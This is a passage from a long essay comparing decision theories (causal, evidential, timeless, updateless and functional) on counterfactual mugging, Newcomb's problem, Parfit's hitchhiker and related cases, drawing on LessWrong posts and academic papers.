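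Suppose she rewrites herself at 7am. At 6am she learned that one coin had landed tails, and the Omega who tossed it will ask her for $100 in the afternoon. A second Omega will toss its own coin at 8am. When she considers rules for her successor, a rule of paying the first Omega is worth −$100, because she gives heads no chance, while a rule of paying the second is worth $4,950. She therefore builds a successor who refuses the first and pays the second. If the second coin also lands tails, the successor faces two identical requests in the afternoon, knows that neither Omega will give her anything, and pays only one of them. All that separates the two is that she learned one result before 7am and the other after it. (Strictly, what matters is when she learned the result. If the first coin had fallen at 6am and nobody had told her how, she would still give heads one half at 7am, and she would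 want to pay that Omega too, provided it could foresee the rewrite.)

Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern in CDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he imagines a CDT agent who revises her decision theory at 7am. She adopts TDT for cases where her source code has its physical effect after 7am and keeps CDT for earlier ones. If Omega examined her at 6am, changing herself at 7am can't physically affect what it found, so she sees no benefit in a rule of taking one box in that game. A TDT agent doesn't have this problem with past predictions, but she has a similar one with past coin tosses, because she sees no benefit in a rule of paying after a toss she already knows she lost.

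Yudkowsky was replying to Drescher, who had proposed building this kind of revision into the decision theory itself. Drescher's agent first chooses which facts to leave out when she compares her acts. She picks the omission that leads to the best outcome, as judged by a theory she already holds, and repeats this until her choice stops changing. In counterfactual mugging, she would do well to omit the fact that the coin landed tails. But if her starting theory is TDT and she already knows about the coin, omitting the fact would lead her to pay and lose $100, so she leaves it in. Yudkowsky objected more generally that the process may reach different results depending on the starting theory. Drescher conceded that the proposal was too simple-minded to be correct.

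Relying on the agent to rewrite itself also weakens the case for TDT over its rivals. Yudkowsky had stressed that a TDT agent pays the hitchhiker's driver in one natural step, without precommitment. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, he also counts it in TDT's favour that EDT and CDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent if they could. (The 7am example suggests that a CDT agent would do so only in part.) But a TDT agent who expects to meet Omega would likewise choose to become something else. One LessWrong commenter accepted this and thought that an AI should refuse Omega's first request, then rewrite itself to pay all the later ones. However, Omega can foresee that plan, so the AI gets nothing if the first coin lands heads.

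### Doubting that one is real

Armstrong had noticed that an agent who might be Omega's simulation can't be sure the coin landed tails when Omega says it did. Suppose that on heads Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of her and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. Exactly one agent hears "tails" however the coin lands, so she should think it equally likely that she is the real one and that she is the copy. She has updated on what she heard, but it no longer rules out heads. If she cares only about the real agent's money, paying is worth $4,950, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss, and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays. This requires the copy to care about money that only the real agent can receive. It also requires Omega to tell the copy something false, although Nesov describes Omega as always honest.

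In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) apply this reasoning to a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem. If the agent is in the predictor's simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B. With equal credence in being real and being simulated, she expects $499,500 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing. They point out that she influences the prediction if she is simulated and the physical choice if she is real, but never both. In TDT, the agent's output determines both.

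This makes a difference when Omega runs more than one simulation. In a case from a LessWrong discussion, Omega asks for $101 on tails and pays only $100 on heads, but on heads it runs two copies of the agent. In advance, she should not want to pay, because the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But suppose she assigns a probability of one third to being the real agent and one third to being each copy, and Omega goes by only one copy's answer. A CDT agent has a one in three chance of being the copy that counts and a one in three chance of losing $101, so she correctly refuses. A TDT agent treats her decision as settling both copies' answers. She calculates that paying gains $100 in two cases out of three and loses $101 in the third, for an expected gain of $33, so she pays. To avoid this mistake, she has to keep the probability of heads at one half however many copies Omega runs,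 and divide that half among them.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that is best in advance is among those CDT then permits, though CDT may permit bad policies as well. In one of their examples, a woman faces a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who has to choose twice and whose choices loosely follow her own. CDT permits her to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is the best policy, but it also permits her never to cooperate, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is the worst. In some problems where the other party's behaviour changes abruptly as the agent's own probabilities change, no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is can guarantee that CDT permits the best policy.

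A more basic difficulty is that Nesov never says how Omega predicts. Omega might work out the agent's answer by a shortcut, without simulating her. Then only the real agent ever hears "tails", and it is true when she hears it, so she refuses to pay. She would therefore pay an Omega that simulates her and refuse one that uses a shortcut, even if both used the same kind of coin, offered the same sums and were equally accurate. This is hard to defend, because the method of prediction makes no difference to what either paying or refusing earns as a policy.

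Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might avoid this problem by treating anything certain to act exactly as she does as an exact copy of herself. She would then think that she might be an entity in the predictor's mind, even when the predictor simulates nobody. An agent who reasons this way pays both Omegas, but she must assign a probability of one half to being something that, on the ordinary view, does not exist and so cannot hear anything. It is unclear how much this differs from declining to update on "tails".

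Another case from the LessWrong discussion is a bigger problem for TDT than for CDT. Omega predicts without simulating anyone. The agent has a penniless friend, Bill, who will simulate her if the coin lands heads and pretend to the simulation that he is Omega asking for money. Bill has no effect on Omega or on the payment. But a TDT agent who knows he will do this can't tell whether she is real or one of his simulations, so she gives heads a probability of one half. Her output already determines Omega's prediction, so without Bill she would refuse to pay only because she gives heads a probability of zero. With Bill, she values paying at $4,950 and pays. The commenter who had been defending the simulation argument said that Bill should make no difference because paying inside his simulation causes nothing, but only a CDT agent can make that argument.

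### Drawing in the other branch

Nesov remarked on LessWrong that a suitable dependency graph can make a TDT agent agree with any updateless decision, including the decision to pay in counterfactual mugging. His point was that TDT does not reach that answer naturally, so somebody has to add a dependence from outside. He was not recommending this approach.

Some unrealised branches belong in an ordinary diagram. In a symmetrical game, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. A TDT agent who has seen tails pays, and ends up $9,900 richer, if her computations on heads and tails provably match. An arrow leads from her output to Omega's forecast of what she would have done on heads, and another leads from the forecast to the money she receives on tails. Nesov's game has no such path, because the forecast earns her money only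 on heads.

To make her pay there, we have to give the heads branch a payoff and count it even though she knows it did not happen. Let w be the weight of a dollar in that branch relative to a dollar in the actual one. Paying is then worth $10,000w − $100, so she pays if w is above 0.01. But her knowledge of the world does not determine w or which branches to draw. We could also add a branch in which she meets No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega, and with enough weight on that branch she would refuse again. If we draw every branch and weight it by its probability before the toss, the diagram gives the right answer, but only because it no longer includes what she learned.

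Another commenter asked to see a diagram that makes TDT pay and was told that no diagram of what is real would do it, though a diagram of what the agent *cares about* would. One writer on LessWrong tried to derive such links from a formal rule. The writer's diagram had nodes for the agent's choice, Omega's prediction, and Omega's imagining her collecting the reward. A reader pointed out that the third node made no difference. The writer agreed and accepted that the agent would refuse to pay under the rule as it stood. Linking her choice to a reward that Omega only imagines gives her no reason to pay, because an imagined reward is not money.

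It doesn't help either to let her choose a whole policy, covering both "heads" and "tails", if she still takes the toss as given. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem where this differs from choosing an act. In counterfactual mugging, every policy that includes paying on tails costs her $100, just as the act of paying does.

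### Caring about what did not happen

If the extra branch stands for something the agent cares about, we may as well include it in her values. She still updates and fully believes that the coin landed tails. But she also wants things to have gone well for herself in the branch where it landed heads, so she pays.

The obvious objection is that this changes the problem, since Nesov stipulates that the agent doesn't care about other branches. One commenter said that getting an agent with one decision theory to follow another by changing its utility function isn't interesting. According to an argument made in connection with *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, a LessWrong post on a variant of updateless decision theory, even a theory without updating doesn't settle counterfactual mugging by itself, because whether paying or refusing is reasonable depends on the agent's utility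 function. An agent may think that her analogues in other possible worlds still aren't her. On this argument, the theory might need a further rule about which utility functions are allowed, perhaps one that excludes selfish ones.

Nor is it enough for her to care about the other branch as much as her own. Suppose that the coin lands tails 999 times in 1,000. An agent who values a dollar equally in both branches will pay $100 for the sake of $10,000, but in advance the policy of paying was worth

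0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

so she pays when she would earlier have wanted herself to refuse. If p was the probability of tails before the toss, she has to value a dollar in the heads branch at (1 − p)/p of a dollar in her own. That is 1 for a fair coin and about 0.001 for this one. Her beliefs have moved on, but her values have to preserve the odds from before the toss. One reader of Armstrong's diagrams described the difference between the two theories in much this way: the agent who refuses stops caring about the other world once she finds out which one she is in, and the updateless agent keeps the weights she started with.

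A LessWrong commenter tried to use a side bet to argue an agent into caring about her counterfactual selves. Before the toss, an agent who is going to pay can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads she collects $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet. On tails she wins the bet and pays $100. She ends up with $4,950 either way, which an agent who refuses to pay cannot guarantee herself. The objection was that Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the toss, and that if she had known in time to bet, she could have committed herself to paying. The commenter agreed that no such argument can start from an agent who doesn't care about her counterfactual selves. The bet shows why an agent who doesn't yet know how the coin landed would want to care, but it gives no reason to care to an agent who already knows and doesn't.

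Dai looked for a principle that would achieve this without changing what the agent wants, and outlined an idea in reply to Yudkowsky's list of unsolved problems. The agent would represent the world as a state machine, a set of states with rules for passing from one to another. She would separate evidence about the structure of the machine from evidence about her path through it. The best decision in any state would be the one given by the policy with the highest expected utility for the whole machine.

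In counterfactual mugging, one state would lead to heads or tails with equal probability. Learning that the coin is biased, or that Omega doesn't keep its word, would be evidence about the structure, and the agent would update on it. Learning that the coin landed tails would only tell her where she is, so she would still choose the policy of paying. This compromise is attractive because it keeps nearly all of ordinary learning, but it isn't obvious how to separate evidence about the structure from evidence about location. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so a complete description of the machine's structure would contain no route to heads. Dai soon added that he had worked for four hours without finding a useful formalism that analyzed the problem well, and that he would keep trying. In August 2009 he instead published the updateless procedure of *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

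### Diagrams with fixed weights

Yudkowsky thought this new theory even stranger than his own. As far as he could make out, it ignored every fact except which inputs the agent's computation had received. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he described how it would combine with TDT. The agent gives each possible universe a weight that she never updates, and each universe has its own causal diagram. She finds every place in every universe where her computation receives exactly the input she has received, including places where Omega is only imagining it. She sets the output in all these places together, follows the arrows in each diagram, and adds up the results by weight. She also counts universes she would ordinarily call logically impossible, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3.

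The diagrams are meant to prevent a mistake that Drescher had described. Suppose an agent can choose among numbered acts, each worth its own number. She works out that act 7 is worth 7, then considers act 6. She knows that she maximises utility, so she reasons that if she chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7, but it is worth only 6. She avoids this contradiction if she sets the output and follows the arrows down from it, because she then draws no conclusions about the reasons that led to the output.

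In counterfactual mugging, the universes where the coin landed heads keep the same total weight as those where it landed tails. The agent's computation receives the input "tails" in both, through Omega's request in the tails universes and within Omega's prediction in the heads universes. The weighted average for "pay" is therefore $4,950 again, and she pays. She still uses the input "tails" to identify which output she is choosing, but she no longer treats it as evidence about the coin.

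## Choosing a policy without updating

Dai's version of the theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses weights that never change but no causal diagrams. He describes worlds as computer programs and the agent as code that some of these programs run.

### Worlds as programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, a string of bits that holds all the AI's memories and sensory data. It has to return an output, Y. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

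Suppose that S returns Y on input X. Every program that calls S on X then receives Y, and may run differently than if S had returned another string. The choice also affects programs that never call S but call other code that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. Nobody can trace all these effects, so Dai gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the ways each program might run. He did not say how it would work, and called this an open problem.

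On this picture the physical universe is a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program her universe is, so she has a list of candidates and cares how each of them runs. (How to translate ordinary wishes into preferences about programs is another problem Dai left open.) In the simplest case, what she wants from one program doesn't depend on how the others run. Her preferences then come down to a fixed weight w for each program and a utility for each way it might run. Let u(Y) be the expected utility of a program's run if S returns Y on X. Summing over all the programs on her list, she returns the output with the highest value:

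value of Y = Σ w × u(Y)

Dai's agent gives each program the same weight whatever X is, and X only determines which of S's outputs she is choosing. If a program doesn't depend on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to the value of every Y, so she can leave it out of the comparison. She doesn't need to set the probability of some of these programs to zero and scale up the rest, as an updating agent would.

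### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which he wrote as a few lines of Python. With the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks on tails, the program does the following:

- It starts the agent's balance at $100.
- If the coin landed tails, it runs S on the input "tails". If S returns "pay", it takes $100 from the balance.
- If the coin landed heads, it runs Omega's predictor on S and the input "tails". If the predictor returns "pay", it adds $10,000 to the balance.

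The agent gives the heads run and the tails run a weight of one half each. She has just received the input "tails", and she compares two outputs. If Omega predicts perfectly, they are worth:

- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

So she pays. Paying comes out $4,950 ahead of refusing, which is what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. She knows that the coin landed tails and that Omega is asking for her money, but she still gives the heads case a weight of one half because her output affects it through the predictor.

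Dai doesn't assume that Omega is infallible. The agent has to examine how Omega works and judge how much its output depends on hers. As before, she pays even if Omega's predictions are only slightly better than chance.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Dai used an example from another of Yudkowsky's posts to answer the objection that an agent who never updates can't learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws them one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw she states a probability that the next ball is red. Her score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came out. She scores 0 if she was certain and right, and −1 if she said 50%.

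There are 3,628,800 orders in which ten balls can come out, and the agent gives them all the same weight. Her input is the list of colours so far. Suppose it is "red, red". In 806,400 of the orders, the first two balls are red, and S receives this input. In the other orders it never does, so what she returns here can't affect her score in them. Of the 806,400, the third ball is red in 302,400 and white in 504,000. If she returns the probability y, the part of her total score that depends on y is

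302,400 × log y + 504,000 × log(1 − y)

This is highest when y is 302,400/806,400, or 3/8. An updating agent would give the same answer, since three of the eight remaining balls are red.

In the run that Dai printed, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's probabilities for red were 50%, 44%, 37.5%, 43%, 50%, 40% and 25%, then 0% for the last three. Her total score was −7.98, and her policy gets the same total whatever order the balls come out in. Someone who said 50% every time would score −10. So the agent responds to evidence as a good forecaster would, although the weight she gives to each order never changes.

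The method reproduces updating here because, as with the resident's boots and shoes, no order's score depends on what S would return for an input that doesn't arise in that order. This condition doesn't hold in counterfactual mugging.

### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai's August 2009 procedure chooses one output for the one input the agent has received. In February 2010 he published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, to handle a game played by two copies of the agent. The copies run the same code and want the same outcome, but one receives the input "1" and the other "2". Each has to choose A or B without communicating. Say each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

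The copy who sees "1" can't tell what A is worth without knowing what S returns for "2". If she thinks S is equally likely to return A or B for "2", each of her options is worth $5. The other copy faces the same tie, and both break it by the same rule. If the rule is to take the first option alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing. Reasoning that copies who think alike will probably choose alike doesn't help her, since that makes A and B look equally bad.

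The original procedure could still succeed, as a defender might point out, if the agent's mathematical intuition were that S returns A for "1" and B for "2". Each copy would then find her own part of this arrangement best, and they would win. But the intuition, not the procedure, would have selected the arrangement. An intuition with A and B the other way round would confirm itself just as well, and the procedure gives her no way to choose between the two.

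The repair is to compare whole policies. There are four:

| Policy | On input "1" | On input "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | A | B | $10 |
| 3 | B | A | $10 |
| 4 | B | B | $0 |

Two policies still tie for best, but both copies go through the same list and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same policy. If it is "A on 1, B on 2", the first copy returns A and the second returns B.

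In the version now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses an output for the input she received, while in UDT 1.1 she chooses a whole policy. The procedure McAllister formalized is UDT 1.1. The two versions agree about counterfactual mugging and the urn, where the agent can work out the best output for each input without knowing her outputs for the others.

UDT 1.1 needs far more computation than UDT 1.0. With two acts and 30 possible inputs, UDT 1.1 has to compare over a billion policies, while UDT 1.0 compares two outputs for the input it receives. Neither is meant as a practical program. Dai presented even his first procedure as a brute-force search only to keep the description simple.

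A commenter on Dai's original post had already come close to the fix. Suppose the agent's creator had unlimited time and wrote a table listing the best output for every input. On receiving X, the agent should work out the table's entry for X and return it. Another reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. This agent pays Omega, because her creator would have wanted her to when writing the code. But she also inherits her creator's attitude to other people. If two programmers would defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, each would write a table that makes the agent defect.

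### Two changes from causal decision theory

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separate two ideas in UDT. The first is that an agent who chooses her computation's output settles that output wherever the computation runs. They credit this idea to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. The second is that the agent should choose a policy before she updates. They credit this idea to Dai, though his first post compared outputs for a single input, and they name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner.

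TDT uses the first idea but not the second. To see what each contributes in counterfactual mugging, we can calculate how much better or worse paying is than refusing for an agent with neither idea, one of them, or both, assuming Omega is infallible.

| | The agent takes tails as given | The agent gives heads one half |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice settles only her own act | −$100 (CDT) | −$50 |
| Her choice settles every instance of the computation | −$100 (TDT) | +$4,950 (UDT) |

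The −$50 is the expected value of paying for an agent who uses the probabilities from before the toss but, like a CDT agent, thinks Omega's prediction is already fixed. Paying costs her $100 half the time and gains her nothing. So neither change is enough on its own.

Some CDT agents would do better than this by choosing a policy early, so that the choice physically causes the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show where this fails. In one, a researcher has a computer virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. He predicts her perfectly from her source code and releases the virus only if he is confident she will pay. Once he has released it, a CDT agent pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. If she had chosen a policy before he read her code, she would have chosen to refuse,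 and he would not have released the virus.

In the other case, the researcher works from a copy of her original code, taken before she could choose anything, so her choice of policy has no physical effect on what he finds. A CDT agent therefore pays even if she compares policies, but a UDT agent refuses because the same computation runs in the copy.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who compares policies can always imitate one who updates, because her options include doing what the updating agent would do after each observation. The reverse is not true. Choosing a policy can therefore never do worse than updating when both are judged by the prior, though someone who has already seen tails may ask why the prior should be the standard.

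### Proofs instead of intuition

Dai had no procedure for what he called "mathematical intuition". Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to replace it, at least for simple problems, with a search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies, looking for a proof that the outcome follows if the agent's algorithm returns that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

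In the blackmail case with the copied code, the best outcome is to lose nothing. There is a proof that refusing leads to this outcome, because the copy would also refuse and the researcher would not release the virus. There is no such proof for paying, since an agent who pays gets blackmailed. So the procedure returns "refuse". The proof has to account for every place the agent's computation runs, so nobody has to list those places or draw a diagram.

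No real program could carry out the search, because no computer can determine in every case whether a proof exists. False suppositions cause a more troubling problem. Suppose an agent's entire code is an instruction to return "low", though "high" would be best for her. Peano arithmetic can prove that she doesn't return "medium". Since anything follows from a falsehood, it can also prove that if she returned "medium", she would get the best outcome. The procedure may then recommend "medium", so supposing the impossible, which Schwarz objects to, leads here to plainly bad advice.

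The procedure avoids this trap when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not return some policy, it could then prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and it would return that policy, contradicting the first proof. So no such first proof exists as long as Peano arithmetic is consistent. This protects only an agent that is running the procedure.

UDT agents can also do badly in games with other players. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human knows only that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. She would have done better if she had been unable to predict him, or if he had known less about her.

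### The other problems behind the theory

Dai had reasons besides counterfactual mugging for giving up updating, and it may not have been his main one. In June 2012 he published *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, whose ten entries include Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma but not counterfactual mugging.

The first item on the list is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some philosophers say one half and others say one third. Dai recalled in the comments that he had written about this kind of question in 1997. He wasn't interested in AI then, but wondered how people would handle probabilities once minds could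 be copied.

A UDT agent can decide what to do without answering. Suppose that at every waking someone offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The policy of buying is worth

0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × 2 × $0.40 = $0.10

so she buys, as if she thought tails more likely than heads. But if only Monday's ticket counts, buying is worth 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × $0.40 = −$0.10, and she declines. Her weights for heads and tails are one half throughout. What changes is how many times her choice takes effect. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the attitude behind this in a few words: "You're all your copies at once." Until she learns which day it is, she acts as if it were both.

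Another entry is the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and Dai suggested in 2009 that a general decision theory should allow for this by default. If every world is real, it is unclear what an agent would mean by asking which one exists. She can still ask how much she cares about each one, and Dai's weights can represent her answer.

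Some of the problems concern what an agent values. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, values only the signals it receives, and Dai wanted an agent that could value the outside world. His agent assigns utility to how the world-programs run, so it gains nothing by tampering with its own senses. Other problems involve decisions that depend on unproved mathematics and the possibility that no computer could simulate our universe.

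One reader objected to an entry on "quantum immortality", the idea that a person always survives in some branch of the quantum world. He argued that once someone has decided how much she values each branch, CDT and EDT will lead her to the same choices as UDT. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood what a decision was. He had considered theories in which nobody can change the wavefunction and a decision only selects the branch in which a person's consciousness continues.

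### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky's later theory, so one might expect it to be TDT under a new name. The formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares give in 2017 show otherwise. Let x be what the agent has observed, and F(x) the output of her decision function on x. In the notation used above:

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | do(a), x)

FDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) p(o | do(F(x) = a))

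In the formula for CDT, x appears to the right of the bar because it is something the agent has learned. In the formula for FDT, x appears only inside F(x), where it identifies the output the agent is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a CDT agent responds to an observation by conditioning on it, while an FDT agent responds by intervening on a different node.

In their paper, they apply the formula to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and include seeing a full box as a condition. That condition is probably a mistake, because the calculation that follows includes the 1% of cases in which the agent takes one box and Omega wrongly leaves box B empty. Conditioning on a full box would exclude those cases.

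In another of their examples, the agent ignores what she has seen even when doing so is very costly. A blackmailer considers sending her a letter threatening to publish something that will cost her $1,000,000 unless she pays him $1,000. He sends it only if he predicts that she will pay, but he wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. As a policy, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses. If a letter arrives anyway, she can infer that he has made a mistake, but she still refuses and loses $1,000,000.

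This also removes part of the problem that Drescher's digit of pi poses for TDT. An agent who doesn't condition on seeing the full box automatically ignores the evidence it seems to give about the digit, but she still needs a diagram in which the digit doesn't depend on her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares list the TDT paper among several works with similar ideas, including Dai's 2009 post, but don't explain how FDT differs from TDT. They say in a footnote that they would prefer the agent to choose a policy, but leave this out for simplicity because it matters only in some multi-agent problems. The printed formula therefore resembles UDT 1.0, while their preferred version resembles UDT 1.1. FDT keeps TDT's diagrams and its node for the output of a computation but, like Dai's theory, does not update on observations.

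They don't discuss counterfactual mugging, but their formula implies that the agent pays if she starts from the probabilities from before the toss, because she has not conditioned on "tails".

### The verdicts compared

The theories give these answers to the four main problems, when each is set up in the usual way:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
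|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Box B alone | Abstain | Refuse | Refuse |
| TDT | Box B alone | Smoke | Pay | Refuse |
| UDT | Box B alone | Smoke | Pay | Pay |

Several entries depend on how one models the problem. A CDT agent who thinks she may be Omega's simulation can take one box and can pay in counterfactual mugging. An EDT agent smokes if she knows her own desires well enough for the tickle defence to work. A TDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker if she recomputes whether he rescued her, but not if she holds her rescue fixed. A UDT agent pays without having to settle this question, because she never conditions on having reached town.

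UDT's answer to the smoking lesion is the least secure. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the LessWrong user AlephNeil (2010) noticed that a tree diagram of the problem seems to look just like one of Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. To get a different answer, he argued that a lesion can make people choose to smoke, without changing what they want, only if it has written part of S before the agent has any say. Applying UDT means working out what S should be, which overwrites whatever the lesion wrote and so removes the correlation between the lesion and the choice. A reader who admired the rest of the post thought this "seems like cheating".

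Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the move by letting the lesion change what the agent wants. In their model, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking. The agent can't tell which kind of person she is, and the two kinds run different computations. Setting the output of her own computation doesn't alter her chance of having the lesion, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares still call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

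Writing the problem as a world-program makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose the program gives half of all people the lesion before it runs S. Survival is then worth $500,000 on average whatever S returns, and smoking adds $1,000, so the agent smokes. Now suppose the program runs S first and gives the lesion to exactly those for whom S returns "smoke". Smoking is then worth $11,000 and abstaining $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so she abstains. No real lesion works like that, but the statistics on smoking and cancer could be the same in both worlds. The agent therefore needs more than the statistics to tell which program to write.

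## Whether refusing to pay is a mistake

Suppose Omega has told a TDT agent and a UDT agent that the coin landed tails. They agree about all the facts, including that paying now loses $100 and that a policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. They disagree about which figure an agent should act on once it knows how the coin landed.

### The certain loss

The argument for refusing needs only one premise, which MacAskill (2019) calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her, she should choose the act that gets her the most. She is certain of both when Omega asks for the money. Paying would lose her $100 and refusing would lose her nothing, so she should refuse.

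MacAskill doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but he uses the principle against FDT in a case he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and has left a note saying the prediction was Right.

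FDT recommends taking Left. A policy of taking Left when she sees the bomb kills her once in a trillion trillion cases, while a policy of taking Right costs her $100 in nearly all of them. Left is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than about 10^26 dollars. MacAskill finds this recommendation harder to believe than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

A commenter on his post noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right, which is also the common-sense choice. The case counts against UDT only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

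Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, an agent can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT she should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that this blackmailer has already threatened her, so she can no longer avoid that position. In the comments he adds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. He doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging either, but his view implies refusing to pay, since the coin toss and the prediction are part of how the situation came about. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

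The researcher Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that there is a clear sense in which UDT gets the most utility, since its policy has the highest expected value according to the prior. MacAskill thought this was a poor standard. He gave the example of an agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. According to her prior, he said, she should choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what she has learned, and that the best policy according to her prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

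He also held that anyone posing a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, because the probabilities depend on that. Counterfactual mugging does this better than Bomb, because Nesov's story includes the fair coin toss. The toss makes the prior clear, but someone who has seen tails can accept that prior and still ask why she should act on probabilities she no longer holds.

However, Guaranteed Payoffs does not help a defender of TDT. The traveller who has reached town is also certain of her payoffs, so the principle implies that she should keep her $100. It also implies that anyone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box should take the extra thousand too. MacAskill and Schwarz can accept these verdicts. A defender of TDT who thinks the traveller should pay needs a reason for refusing Omega that doesn't also justify refusing the driver.

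### Who gets the money

One possible difference between Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging is that the traveller herself benefits from being someone who pays. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* calls problems like Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem "all-upside", because an updateless agent does better in the situation she is actually in. If the driver never errs, a traveller gets home if she would pay and dies if she would refuse. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because an agent who pays $100 on tails gets nothing in return. She would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

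Philosophy already had a rule that separates the cases in this way. According to *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018), David Gauthier held in 1986 that if adopting a disposition is rational, so is acting on it later. By 1993 he held instead that an agent should carry out a plan only if by doing so she ends up better off than if she had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test because she would be dead without her plan to pay, but the agent whom Omega asks for $100 fails it because she would still have the money if she had not planned to pay.

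Greene objects that Gauthier's later rule works for assurances but not for threats. If an agent threatens to do something against her own interests and the threat fails, she would be better off if she had never made it. The rule requires her to back down, and anyone who can predict this will ignore her threats.

Gauthier's rule also isn't quite the same as TDT's. In Bomb, a planner who takes Left burns to death and would have been better off without the plan, so Gauthier's rule recommends Right. But whether there is a bomb depends on the output of the agent's computation, so a TDT agent who recomputes whatever depends on that output takes Left, just as she pays the driver. Gauthier's test is whether the agent ends up better off, while TDT's is whether the unwelcome fact depends on her choice. The two tests give the same answer for the hitchhiker and for counterfactual mugging, but not for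 Bomb. A TDT agent can therefore face a worse objection than missing Omega's $10,000, and she doesn't avoid it by refusing to pay.

Some people have tried to apply the lesson of the all-upside cases to counterfactual mugging. The wiki entry describes a Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which two LessWrong users, Chris Leong and Cousin_it, devised independently. It is the symmetrical game in which Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, and payers end up $9,900 ahead either way. The entry mentions the claim that this game demonstrates that an agent should consider the counterfactual as well as her own branch. The game does show that what she would have done on heads can affect what she receives on tails, but not that she should give up money on tails for the sake of what she would have received on heads.

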